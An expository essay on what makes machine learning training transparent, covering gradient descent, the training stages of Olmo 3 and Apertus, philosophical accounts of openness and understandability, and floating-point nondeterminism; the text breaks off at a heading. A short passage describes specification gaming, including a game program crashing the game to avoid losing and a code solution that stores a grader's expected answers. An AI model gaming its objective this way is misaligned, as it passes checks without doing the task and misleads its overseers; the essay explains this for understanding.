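# Transparency of machine learning training: what it means for a training process to be openly understandable

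## What a training process consists of

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. Developers set up a training process that works through data and adjusts a large set of numbers until the program does its task well enough. The finished program is called a model. Developers make language models such as those behind ChatGPT this way, as well as image classifiers and many credit-scoring systems. Transparency of training concerns whether the people who need information about the training process can get it and understand it. This is hard to discuss without knowing the parts of a training process, so this section begins with a model small enough to train by hand.

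### One weight, one step

A model is a function that calculates an output from an input using adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). The simplest case has a single weight *w* and predicts *w* × *x* for an input *x*. Suppose the training data contain one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. A person can see that *w* should be 3, but the training algorithm adjusts *w* using only the error. It starts from an arbitrary value, say *w* = 1, which gives a prediction of 2.

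The loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is the squared error, (prediction − target)², which here comes to (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. For this model it equals 2 × *x* × (prediction − target), or 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16, and the minus sign means that the loss falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope:

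new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps move the weight gradually closer to 3.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose and gradient descent does not adjust. At a rate of 0.25, this same model alternates between 1 and 5 forever, and at any higher rate it diverges. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) gives the general rule that too high a rate makes training oscillate or diverge, while too low a rate makes it extremely slow.

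*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) pictures the loss for two weights as a landscape in which each point is a choice of weights, the height is the loss, and training is a walk downhill. A present-day network has billions of weights, arranged in layers that feed one another, so its loss can't be pictured this way, but the arithmetic still works. The gradient is a list with one slope per weight, which an algorithm called backpropagation computes by working from the output back through the layers. Training then adjusts each weight by its own small step.

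### Batches, chance and checkpoints

Real training datasets are far too large to use in full at every step. The algorithm instead takes a limited set of examples, called a batch, averages the gradient over it, and makes one step per batch. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes this as a compromise between using a single example per step, which takes little computation but gives a noisy direction, and using the whole dataset, which gives the true gradient but takes much more computation. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and the same book advises shuffling the data randomly before each new epoch. The order of the data is thus part of the process and can affect the result.

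Training also involves chance at the start, when developers set the network's weights to random numbers. If all the weights in a layer began with the same value, they would tend to receive the same gradient and remain identical. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from one chosen number, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the generator can reproduce the same initial weights.

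During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a crash and measure progress. Outsiders can also use checkpoints to see when something changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six language models before and after the later stages of training. It could follow the change step by step only in the three models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage.

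### The stages of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its basic loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most capable language models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest downloadable ones typically come without their data, code and recipes. Real figures for the scale of training therefore have to come from the exceptions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that also published the training data,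 code and checkpoints. The models are small by commercial standards. Olmo 3 Think 32B, the larger of those that reason in writing before answering, went through the following stages.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected web text, synthetic mathematics, code, questions and answers | Two runs of 100 billion tokens |
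| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with reasoning and answers written out | About 2.25 million examples |
| Preference tuning | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a means of grading the answer | About 105,000 prompts |

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. The first three stages took about 47 of those days. At $2 per processor-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million, excluding the research used to develop the training process.

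In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large dataset. For the 7-billion-weight model, each batch held about 4.2 million tokens, so training on 5.93 trillion tokens took roughly 1.4 million gradient steps. The learning rate rose from zero to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then declined. The team lengthened the second half of this schedule to cover the full dataset for the smaller model, but ended the schedule early, at 5.5 trillion tokens, for the larger one.

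At this stage, people mostly choose the data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering for spam, length, repetition and language left about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then used an algorithm to help decide how much of each topic and source to include. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted results, subject to limits on repetition. The chosen mixture had a larger share of science and software than the web naturally does, and favoured Python over Java. Because people chose the tests and limits rather than each proportion, explaining why Olmo 3 saw so much text about software requires examining the tests as well as the data.

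Gradient descent finds the content of the weights by itself; no one on the team writes a rule of grammar or a multiplication table into the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. They mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards.

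Mid-training continues with the same loss on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data. Choosing the mixture can mean trading performance in one subject for performance in another. When the Olmo team tried a mixture without mathematics, code or reasoning examples, the model scored 27.5 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final mixture. A mixture heavy in those subjects raised the mathematics score to 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. For the 32-billion-weight model, the team ran the stage twice with the data in different orders and carried forward the average of the two sets of weights, which neither run had produced by itself. The averaged model scored 69.7 in mathematics, compared with 66.8 and 65.4 for the separate runs.

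After these stages, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on prompts paired with good answers. People can write the answers, but for Olmo 3 Think other models generated most of them, chiefly QwQ-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and R1 from its competitor DeepSeek. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. It makes the new model depend on a training process that its developers did not run and may know little about. The Olmo team evidently expected unwanted traits to carry over, since it filtered out both examples that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". It also tried four learning rates in parallel, compared the results on benchmarks and a set of informal questions (a "vibe test", in the report's words), and merged two of the checkpoints. Gradient descent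 again determines how the new model generalises from two million examples to questions not among them.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers. Olmo 3 uses a method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss falls as the model makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 did not have anyone judge the pairs. It took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family, on the assumption that the large model would usually do better. In one experiment, the choice of objective had a large effect. Further supervised fine-tuning on the better answers lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas preference tuning on those answers paired with the worse ones raised it to 72.9. A list of the texts in the training set would not show which method had been used.

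In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a grader scores them. For the early chat assistants, people compared pairs of answers, and a separate model learned to predict their verdicts and supplied the scores. Olmo 3's training uses different graders for different tasks. For mathematics, a program compares the result with a reference answer and gives 1 or 0. For code, a program runs tests on the answer. For open conversation, another language model, Qwen3 32B, gives the answer a score between 0 and 1.

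The algorithm compares each score with the average for the same prompt. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25, so the right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, no score differs from the average, and the team drops the group. People choose the prompts, the graders and when to stop, but the algorithm finds the way of answering that earns the score, which may not be what the developers intended. When the team trained only on precise instruction-following, scores for general chat fell as the instruction-following scores rose.

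The choice of when to stop training can affect a model's abilities. The first release of Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team later extended the run to 2,300 steps, stopping for lack of computing power. The model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on one test of instruction-following and fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on a test of chat. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from answers it generates during the run, which here averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so a published list of prompts covers only part of the training data.

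Developers choose the order of the training stages. In Apertus 1.5, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, Xu and colleagues put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, the reverse of Olmo's order. In a final stage, they train only the smaller model towards a published charter of principles. Apertus 1.5 starts from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens, so an account of its training has to include the training of its predecessor. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats fixed data and model-generated data in one common scheme, with no separate algorithm for each stage, so the familiar division into stages may not last.

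### The process and its product

Training produces a file of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, the file takes up about 14 gigabytes. The training process is everything that led to that file. The training regime is whatever determines how a model is trained, including the data and their order, the objectives, the algorithm and its settings, the code and hardware, the stages, and the decisions behind them. Ettinger and colleagues make the same distinction between product and process when they argue that developers should open the whole "model flow" and not only its endpoint. Their own release comes close to this, although its pre-training data are, according to a footnote, a reconstruction of what the runs sampled.

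One cannot in general work out the training process from the finished model. In the toy model, the weight started at 1 and, with a learning rate of 0.05, reached 1.8 after one step. A start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.075 would have produced the same weight. If one weight's history can be unrecoverable after a single step, inspecting billions of weights after a million steps is unlikely to reveal how they were trained, though they may hold traces of the process.

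For a model's training to be transparent to someone, they need both the training materials and an understanding of how training shaped the model. For Olmo 3, much of this material can be downloaded, including trillions of tokens of data, the code, the logs and the checkpoints. A person could have all of it and still be unable to say why the model answers a particular question as it does, or even which of the developers' many decisions made a difference.

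## Openness and understandability are separate conditions

A definition of transparency has to distinguish access to a training process from understanding it. In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, Nyrup (2022) offers a definition that suits training well, although he starts from the more general problem of non-experts who have to rely on experts' work.

On his account, transparency involves at least openness and comprehensibility. Openness means communicating the relevant information to the right audience or making it accessible to them. Comprehensibility, or understandability, means that this audience can understand and use the information. Both require explicitness, which means that whoever communicates the information must be aware of it and able to express it in a way that achieves openness and comprehensibility.

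Developers can fail to be explicit because they don't know something. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, point out that even experts often don't know how a model gets from input to output, and may need tools for interpreting it before they can describe it honestly. Developers can also know something without being able to put it into words. Nyrup notes that some of scientists' knowledge is know-how and habit, which they may be unable to spell out without distorting it. The "vibe test" that helped the Olmo team choose between checkpoints probably drew on such knowledge. A team can publish the questions and name the winner, but it will have more trouble explaining why one set of answers felt better.

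A developer can state a fact only once it has been made explicit, but can release material containing facts that nobody has yet made explicit. For example, a developer might publish a dataset without knowing that it includes ten thousand copies of the same advertisement, and an outsider with a search program could find them. Releasing raw material therefore lets people with enough skill and computing power make explicit what the developer could not.

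### Four training processes

If openness and understandability are independent, every combination of them should be possible. Four cases cover the combinations.

| Training process | Open to outsiders | Understood | Transparent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public archive of trillions of tokens and all code | Yes | Only in small parts | Skilled researchers, for narrow questions |
| Process that a company understands and keeps secret | No | Yes, by its staff | The company's staff |
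| Small model with published data and method | Yes | Yes | Anyone who knows some statistics |
| Secret process that puzzles its own developers | No | No | Nobody |

The public archive resembles Olmo 3. A person reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 35,000 years to read the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train the larger model. A researcher can find out whether the data contained a certain exam question by searching for it, without reading everything, and for that purpose the process is transparent to her. But if she wants to know why the model gives cautious answers about medicine, she may find nothing she can use in the same archive.

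Disclosing too much can hide information. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, use a distinction between inadvertent opacity, where important facts get lost in the mass of what an organisation discloses, and strategic opacity, where the organisation discloses that much on purpose. For example, an organisation might strategically answer a request for its records by printing all of them, on hundreds of reams of paper. The publishers of a training archive can hide important facts in its volume without meaning to.

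The company with a secret has the reverse problem. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, holds that information about how a system came to be designed almost always exists, but that the people who need it for a review generally can't get it. Amazon's experience with a program for screening CVs shows how little may stand between such information and its audience. As Cofone and Strandburg (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the program systematically disadvantaged women, and the company realised this when it tested it. Reuters reported the story in 2018. It takes no statistics to grasp that a program marks women down, so for job applicants openness was the only thing missing. (For an audience without access, "understandable" has to mean that they would understand the information if they had it.)

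For the small model, suppose a clinic uses only patients' ages to predict how many days they will stay. It fits a straight line to 200 anonymised records, with squared error as the loss, and publishes the records, the method and the result: two days, plus one for every twenty years of age. Unless all the patients are the same age, exactly one line has the lowest loss. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate will approach that line from any starting point, so the history of the weights hardly matters. Anyone with a spreadsheet can recompute the line, delete a record and see how far the line moves. A patient may not be able to do this, but she can understand the published rule, which may be all she needs.

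In the last case, a firm buys a dataset, runs standard training software on it and sells whichever model scores well. Its engineers have access to everything but still cannot say what the model has learned to respond to. Ananny and Crawford recall similar cases at large companies, whose image-recognition products mislabelled Black people or failed to detect their faces. They report that the engineers could not say precisely where the problem arose, even with total access to the design. If the firm published its files, they would become another archive that nobody could make sense of, because the firm has no understanding of its process to pass on.

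### Three sources of opacity

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell asked what makes machine learning opaque. She distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies and states, a lack of technical literacy, and a mismatch between the scales of mathematical optimisation and human reasoning. Each prevents a training process from meeting a different part of the definition.

Secrecy prevents openness. It is also the easiest of the three obstacles to remove, because whoever keeps the secret can decide to share it, even if there are commercial and security reasons not to.

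A lack of technical literacy prevents only some audiences from understanding a training process. Teaching and plain language help them, and so can other people's expertise. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) treat who should find a system transparent as a key question, and cite a call for a "critical audience" able to engage with what developers disclose. A citizen who can't read training code may still benefit from its publication if a journalist or a regulator can read it. But she then relies on their judgement, and the process is transparent to them rather than to her.

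The mismatch of scale defeats understandability for everyone, including the developers, so it also undermines explicitness. One reason Nyrup gives is that the weights of a large model interact non-linearly. The effect of changing one weight depends on the values of many others, so nobody can study them one at a time and add up the results. The other reason is that models find correlations beyond what people know about a subject, so there may be no existing concept to describe what a model has found. The small network that did clock arithmetic by Fourier transforms is a mild example, since mathematicians had known that method for two centuries.

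The three sources often occur together, and removing secrecy may only reveal the others. Openness is still useful for large models, even if nobody understands their weights. Cofone and Strandburg think the importance of technical opacity is overstated, because developers can disclose a great deal about even the most inscrutable system, such as the characteristics of its training data, its main design parameters and how its errors fall on different groups.

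### Transparent to whom, and for what

In three of the four cases, whether the process is transparent depends on who is asking. A training process is transparent to an audience for a particular purpose if the audience can access the information that purpose requires and understands it well enough to use it. It matters, for instance, whether the audience needs to know the algorithm, the code or one particular run, a distinction the philosopher Kathleen Creel introduced.

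A training process can be open in this sense without being published. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish three audiences: the people a system makes decisions about, the general public and commercial competitors. Each would use information differently, so Cofone and Strandburg favour disclosure that varies with the audience. If a regulator sees a company's training records under a duty of confidentiality, the process is open to the regulator and closed to everyone else. The company could then truthfully call the process "transparent to the regulator", but not simply "transparent".

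People who use the word "transparency" without naming an audience tend to misunderstand one another. Mei and colleagues collect seven definitions from different fields. Researchers concerned with reproducibility mean disclosing what others need to obtain the same performance, while those concerned with data collection mean that consumers can understand how a company gathers data and its privacy policy. Under Mei and colleagues' own standard, information must be understandable to its recipient, help explain the behaviour that users observe, and be honest. Nyrup's two conditions do not include honesty, so a developer could meet them with a clear, accessible but false account of its training. Mei and colleagues also warn that disclosing too much can overload people and lower their trust.

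There is some evidence that current practice serves users less well than policymakers and builders. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 policymakers. They asked how important 13 features were, from source citations to information about training data, and whether each was available in a tool the respondent used. All three groups rated the features about equally important, with averages between 82 and 84 out of 100. Perceived availability was 47% among users, 60% among policymakers and 65% among builders. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders.

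These are perceptions, and the groups may have had different tools in mind. Smith and colleagues also excluded "don't know" answers when they calculated availability, and 121 of the 400 respondents gave that answer about independent audits. They recruited most of the policymakers through acquaintances, so this group may not be typical. The survey is still directly relevant to what openness means, because only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and risks, compared with 73% of builders. Under Nyrup's definition, either communicating information or making it accessible is enough. A document on a company's website is accessible to an engineer who knows where to look, but the survey suggests that it often isn't accessible to the general public.

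In the same survey, people within a single audience wanted different information for different purposes. When users imagined a low-stakes request for information, 12% put a statement of the system's limits among the three features they would find most useful, compared with 44% when they imagined a question about health. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan (2022) gives a philosophical reason for such a shift. She argues that people should demand more transparency about a model's inferences when the inductive risk, or risk of being wrong, is greater. On this view, knowledge of training that is enough for a film recommender may be far too little for a model that looks for tumours.

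### Reasons and values

Nyrup distinguishes epistemic transparency, which is openness and clarity about the justifications and uncertainties behind a decision, from value transparency, which is openness and clarity about the values in it. He counts a decision as value-laden if developers could reasonably have chosen otherwise and the alternatives differ in their potential effects on things people care about, even if nobody had values in mind when making it.

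Suppose a model estimates the probability *p* that a patient is ill, and its developers count a missed illness as ten times as bad as a needless referral. The expected harm is 10 × *p* from sending the patient home and 1 − *p* from a referral. Sending the patient home is worse when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so the system refers everyone above that threshold. If the developers had counted the two errors as equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and a patient with a 20% probability of illness would be sent home instead of referred. The 20% estimate and its margin of error belong to epistemic transparency, whereas the ten-to-one ratio expresses a value. Developers can build such a ratio into the loss, where it affects every step of training.

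Value transparency allows developers to make such choices if they tell people which values are involved. A more demanding alternative would leave all the choices to the people they affect. The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed something close to this for science, with experts setting out the options and uncertainties and letting others decide which risks to take. Nyrup doubts that this is practicable, because experts make too many choices to analyse them all. The problem is even greater when training a large model. To report the consequences of every combination of just twenty yes-or-no decisions, the Olmo team would have needed more than a million training runs, at $2.75 million each.

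Nyrup divides value transparency further. Retrospective value transparency concerns the values that motivated or influenced a decision, and prospective value transparency concerns the effects that relying on the decision may have. Retrospective transparency works fairly well for the way developers turn a vague goal into a trainable task. For example, a company might want a model that finds good job applicants but train it to predict sales figures, because sales are easier to measure than teamwork. Asking the designers what they wanted and why they settled for sales will reveal most of what matters.

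Stating the motives behind a choice works less well when the choice has effects that nobody foresaw. Nyrup discusses a system that selected patients for extra care, using past healthcare spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tend to have less money to spend on healthcare than other equally ill patients, so the system put them at a disadvantage. Even a full and sincere statement of the designers' motives would not have revealed this. Someone had to compare the system's choices with how ill the patients were.

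The difficulty is greatest in specification gaming, where a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Nyrup mentions a game-playing program that learned to exploit bugs and crash the game just before it would have lost. The designers had specified what counted as losing but hadn't considered that a game might not end. The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning on code. If a grader runs three tests on a list-sorting program, a program that only stores the three expected answers gets full marks.

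Specification gaming is a failure of explicitness. Designers may be willing to publish every document they have, and readers may understand every word, but the unintended solution will be missing because no one knew of it when the documents were written. Afterwards, it usually seems obvious how a better objective would have prevented it. Nyrup adds that a system might also game its objective too subtly for anyone to see a failure, for instance by settling on one of several plausible readings of a goal. Developers would then have to notice that a choice had occurred before they could disclose it.

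### Does seeing lead to knowing?

Ananny and Crawford reject the usual argument for transparency, that observing a system gives insight into it and that this insight gives the power to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency. Some concern understanding, since seeing the parts of a complex system does not show how it behaves. People learn that better by interacting with the system, and some systems baffle even those who built them. Other limitations concern power. Exposure changes little if the exposed party does not mind it or nobody can act on it, and it can harm people whose privacy or safety depends on concealment. Ananny and Crawford also object that code and data provide only a snapshot of a changing system, and that a system consists of people and institutions as well as software. They want observers to look across the whole system instead of inside one component.

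The word "transparency" makes it easy to mistake openness for understanding. Larsson and Heintz trace the word to a common metaphor in which knowing is seeing, so visible things seem known and the word itself sounds like praise.

The objection succeeds against a demand for openness alone, as the public archive illustrates. The two-part definition avoids much of it by also requiring understanding, so a process that people can see but not understand doesn't count as transparent to them. The objection about snapshots also has less force for training than for a service that changes while people use it, because a training run has a beginning and an end, and its developers can save checkpoints along the way. The definition of a training regime already includes the decisions of the people and institutions behind it, though an account of those decisions is harder to publish than a dataset.

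Even full transparency would not guarantee that anyone could correct a bad decision, and some information should stay with a limited audience. Walmsley (2020) therefore argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that policy should pay more attention to contestability, the possibility of challenging a system's decisions. This may achieve fairness in some cases even if nobody fully understands the system. Holding developers to account requires other measures as well as transparency.

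### Are goals and outcomes enough?

Kroll raises the opposite challenge. He thinks any system, including software that people call inscrutable, can be understood through its design, which covers what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. It can also be understood through its inputs, outputs and effects. Disclosing code or data is neither necessary nor sufficient for either kind of understanding. If a system still seems opaque, in his view, the people who control it have chosen to build or run it that way, and treating the opacity as inevitable excuses them. Aviation relies on very complex systems that still have robust safety guarantees, and engineers in such fields write documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.

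A precedent from physics seems to support him. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that the philosopher Paul Humphreys linked early neural networks to debates about Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. The parallel is imperfect because physicists choose a simulation's rules, but nobody chooses the rule that a trained model ends up following.

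That difference limits what outcome checks can reveal. Nyrup cites a skin lesion classifier that learned that malignant lesions were more often photographed next to a ruler. Suppose a test set contains 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions, with a ruler in 45 of the malignant photographs and 5 of the benign ones. A model that relies only on rulers would classify 90 of the 100 correctly, but in a clinic where nobody uses rulers, it would miss every cancer. The developers stated a sensible goal and checked the outcome, but the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

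Kroll responds that developers should go beyond test scores by checking whether a model measures what it is supposed to measure, and should keep checking it in use. He would reject a credit model that judged borrowers by their clothes, however well clothing predicted income. But an evaluator has to suspect clothes or rulers before testing for them, and Kroll concedes that audits of inputs and outputs can never guarantee a full account of a system's mechanism. Monitoring would eventually show that the skin classifier fails, after some patients had been misdiagnosed, but it would not show that the photographs were the cause. Developers would need to know that to retrain the model properly.

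Kroll's argument also assumes that a system has a purpose against which people can judge it. This holds for his main examples, credit scoring and bail decisions. But Smith and colleagues describe generative AI as a medical, educational, creative and professional tool with a practically unlimited range of uses, and nobody can write a complete list of requirements for such a tool. A language model's developers also don't always have the design information that Kroll considers available in every case. The Olmo team could explain why it used answers from QwQ-32B and R1, but not the decisions that had shaped those models.

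A regulator deciding whether a credit-scoring system can stay on the market may well need only a well-documented design and good evidence of the system's effects. But a developer investigating why a model learned the wrong thing, or a researcher trying to predict whether the next training run will repeat the mistake, needs information about the training itself.

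## Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

A developer who needs information about training can look at the algorithm, the code, or the record of a particular run. Creel (2019) argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that these give three separate forms of transparency. She sets aside secrecy and lack of technical expertise, and asks what remains opaque to skilled people with full access.

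Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the general rules it follows to turn an input into an output. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual data and hardware used.

The code needs separate attention because programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways and make mistakes in some of them. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented one model with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed, although everyone knew what the packages were supposed to calculate.

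Some errors appear only in the run. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data even if the algorithm and the code are both correct. Large training clusters have a similar problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that in a recurring training job on about 32,000 graphics processors, 37 failures, or 5.5% of the total, came from numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which hardware calculates a wrong result without reporting a fault. To find the defective machines, the engineers ran a repeatable training program on single servers and looked for results that differed. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data, caught errors in arithmetic circuits, which the error correction built into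 memory does not cover.

The data are also part of the run. Creel mentions Google researchers who had an image classifier generate pictures of dumbbells. The pictures included arms, and the researchers suspected that every dumbbell in the training images had an arm holding it. They could not have learned this by reading the training code.

### Having one form without the others

Creel argues that a person can have any of these forms of transparency without the others. Her examples come mostly from scientific software, but similar ones are easy to construct for training.

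Suppose a hospital physicist trains a classifier with a commercial service. The manual names the algorithm and the loss function, and she knows both from textbooks. She cannot see the service's code, and the service keeps no record of which machines it used or in what order it read her images. She has functional transparency of the training algorithm, but no transparency of the code or the run.

A programmer at another firm inherits a training program that his predecessors patched for ten years. He can say what each function does and where it sends its results. But the patches have altered the loss so often that he cannot state what the program as a whole minimises, and he has never seen the data it ran on. Creel, drawing on Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg's work on climate models, calls such a patch a kludge, meaning a local fix that makes a program work but has no principled justification.

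A technician in a data centre may know a training run in detail without knowing the code or the algorithm. She has a complete log of the run, including the machines, the order of the data and every checkpoint, and she can show that a faulty processor corrupted the weights at a certain step. But she has only a compiled copy of the software, which she cannot read, and nobody has told her which algorithm it implements.

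The programmer's case is the weakest of these. If structural transparency means knowing how the code realises the algorithm, it seems to require knowing which algorithm that is. Creel is arguing against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who expected people to understand a complex model once they could break it down into acceptable steps. She replies that someone can break a program down line by line and still not see what the lines do together. She is right, but by her own account such a breakdown is only a partial form of structural transparency. Her claim of independence therefore holds for people who, like the programmer, know the parts of a program, but it is doubtful for anyone who fully understands how the parts work together.

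### The algorithm that learns and the one that is learned

A machine learning system contains at least two algorithms. One guides the learning, such as gradient descent, and the other is the trained model that the learning produces. Creel applies functional transparency to both and encourages others to subdivide it. Developers of a deep neural network usually have functional transparency for the learning algorithm but not for the learned one. They can trace a small network's response to an image neuron by neuron without knowing how those responses produce the right classification. A company that says it knows "the algorithm" behind its model may therefore mean only gradient descent, while its customers care about the learned algorithm.

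In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for the learning algorithm alone. His notion is narrower than Creel's, but it requires understanding how the algorithm will behave as well as knowing which one is used. According to Lipton, linear models meet this standard because people understand the shape of their error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets.

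The model with a single weight *w*, whose correct value was 3, shows what such a proof provides. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between *w* and 3 by the same factor:

factor = 1 − 8 × learning rate

At a rate of 0.05 the factor is 0.6, so the distance shrinks at every step. At a rate of 0.25 the factor is −1, which is why the weight jumped back and forth between 1 and 5. Any rate between 0 and 0.25 leads to 3 from every starting point, and we can know this without running the program.

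Lipton held that deep learning lacks this kind of transparency because its methods work well in practice, but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. The developers of Olmo 3 had functional transparency in Creel's sense, since they knew which algorithm they were using, but they lacked algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense because they had no proof of what solution it would reach.

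### Following the steps

Under Humphreys's definition, as Zednik explains it in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, a system is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain another step or the output. Because opacity is relative to people and times, a training run may be opaque to its developers today and less so next year. The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. For a deep network, Zednik thinks it is often more useful to know the abstract features that the network has learned than its individual weights.

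In earlier work, Humphreys had written that a process too fast and complex to follow would become transparent if one could slow it down and examine each step. Creel's first objection is that the obstacle is size, not speed, because every calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow and people can still read the logs afterwards. The smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, took roughly 1.4 million gradient steps, each of which adjusted 7 billion weights. Checking every adjustment at one a second would take about 300 million years. The second objection is that even a reader with that much time might not see how the steps interact, or how much each contributed to the result.

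Lipton has a notion that avoids part of this problem. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel objects that this may be possible for one input and hopeless for the rest. A program might have a single path that anyone can follow, namely the one that immediately prints an error message, and nobody would call the whole program transparent for that reason. Nor would it help to require every path, since the number of possible inputs is infinite. What people need, in her view, is knowledge of how the parts relate to one another, from which they can work out what the system will do with an input they have not tried. (She allows that Lipton may have meant every path all along. Her objection concerns simulatability and leaves his algorithmic transparency untouched.)

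The same holds for training. The formula for the one-weight model covers both the approach to 3 at a rate of 0.05 and the endless jumping at 0.25, but someone who only watched the run at 0.05 would learn nothing about the jumping.

### Why the same training can give different weights

If developers can't follow every step, they might at least hope to repeat the run. This is harder than it sounds, because of the way computers add. They usually store the numbers used in training in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers that the format can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. The order of an addition can therefore change its result:

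(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

In the upper line, 1 + 100,000,000 rounds back to 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears. If these three numbers were contributions to the gradient of one weight, then at a learning rate of 0.05 the weight would stay the same in one case and move by 0.05 in the other. Real contributions rarely differ this much in size, and the order of addition usually affects only the last few digits.

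*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in language models. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units that work at the same time. In the fast version of the gradient calculation for attention (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another), each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. Nothing controls the order in which the units finish, so the same processor can produce slightly different gradients from the same data.

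Changing the hardware introduces further differences. Software libraries can split up the sums in a matrix multiplication in many ways. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device typically uses the same split each time, but two types of processor may use different ones. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some processors round once when they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple one. The number of processors can also matter, because conventional software arranges the training examples differently when it divides them among more machines.

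Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism, getting the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, getting exactly the same result on different hardware. Publishing the code, the data and the seed does not guarantee either.

### How far the runs diverge

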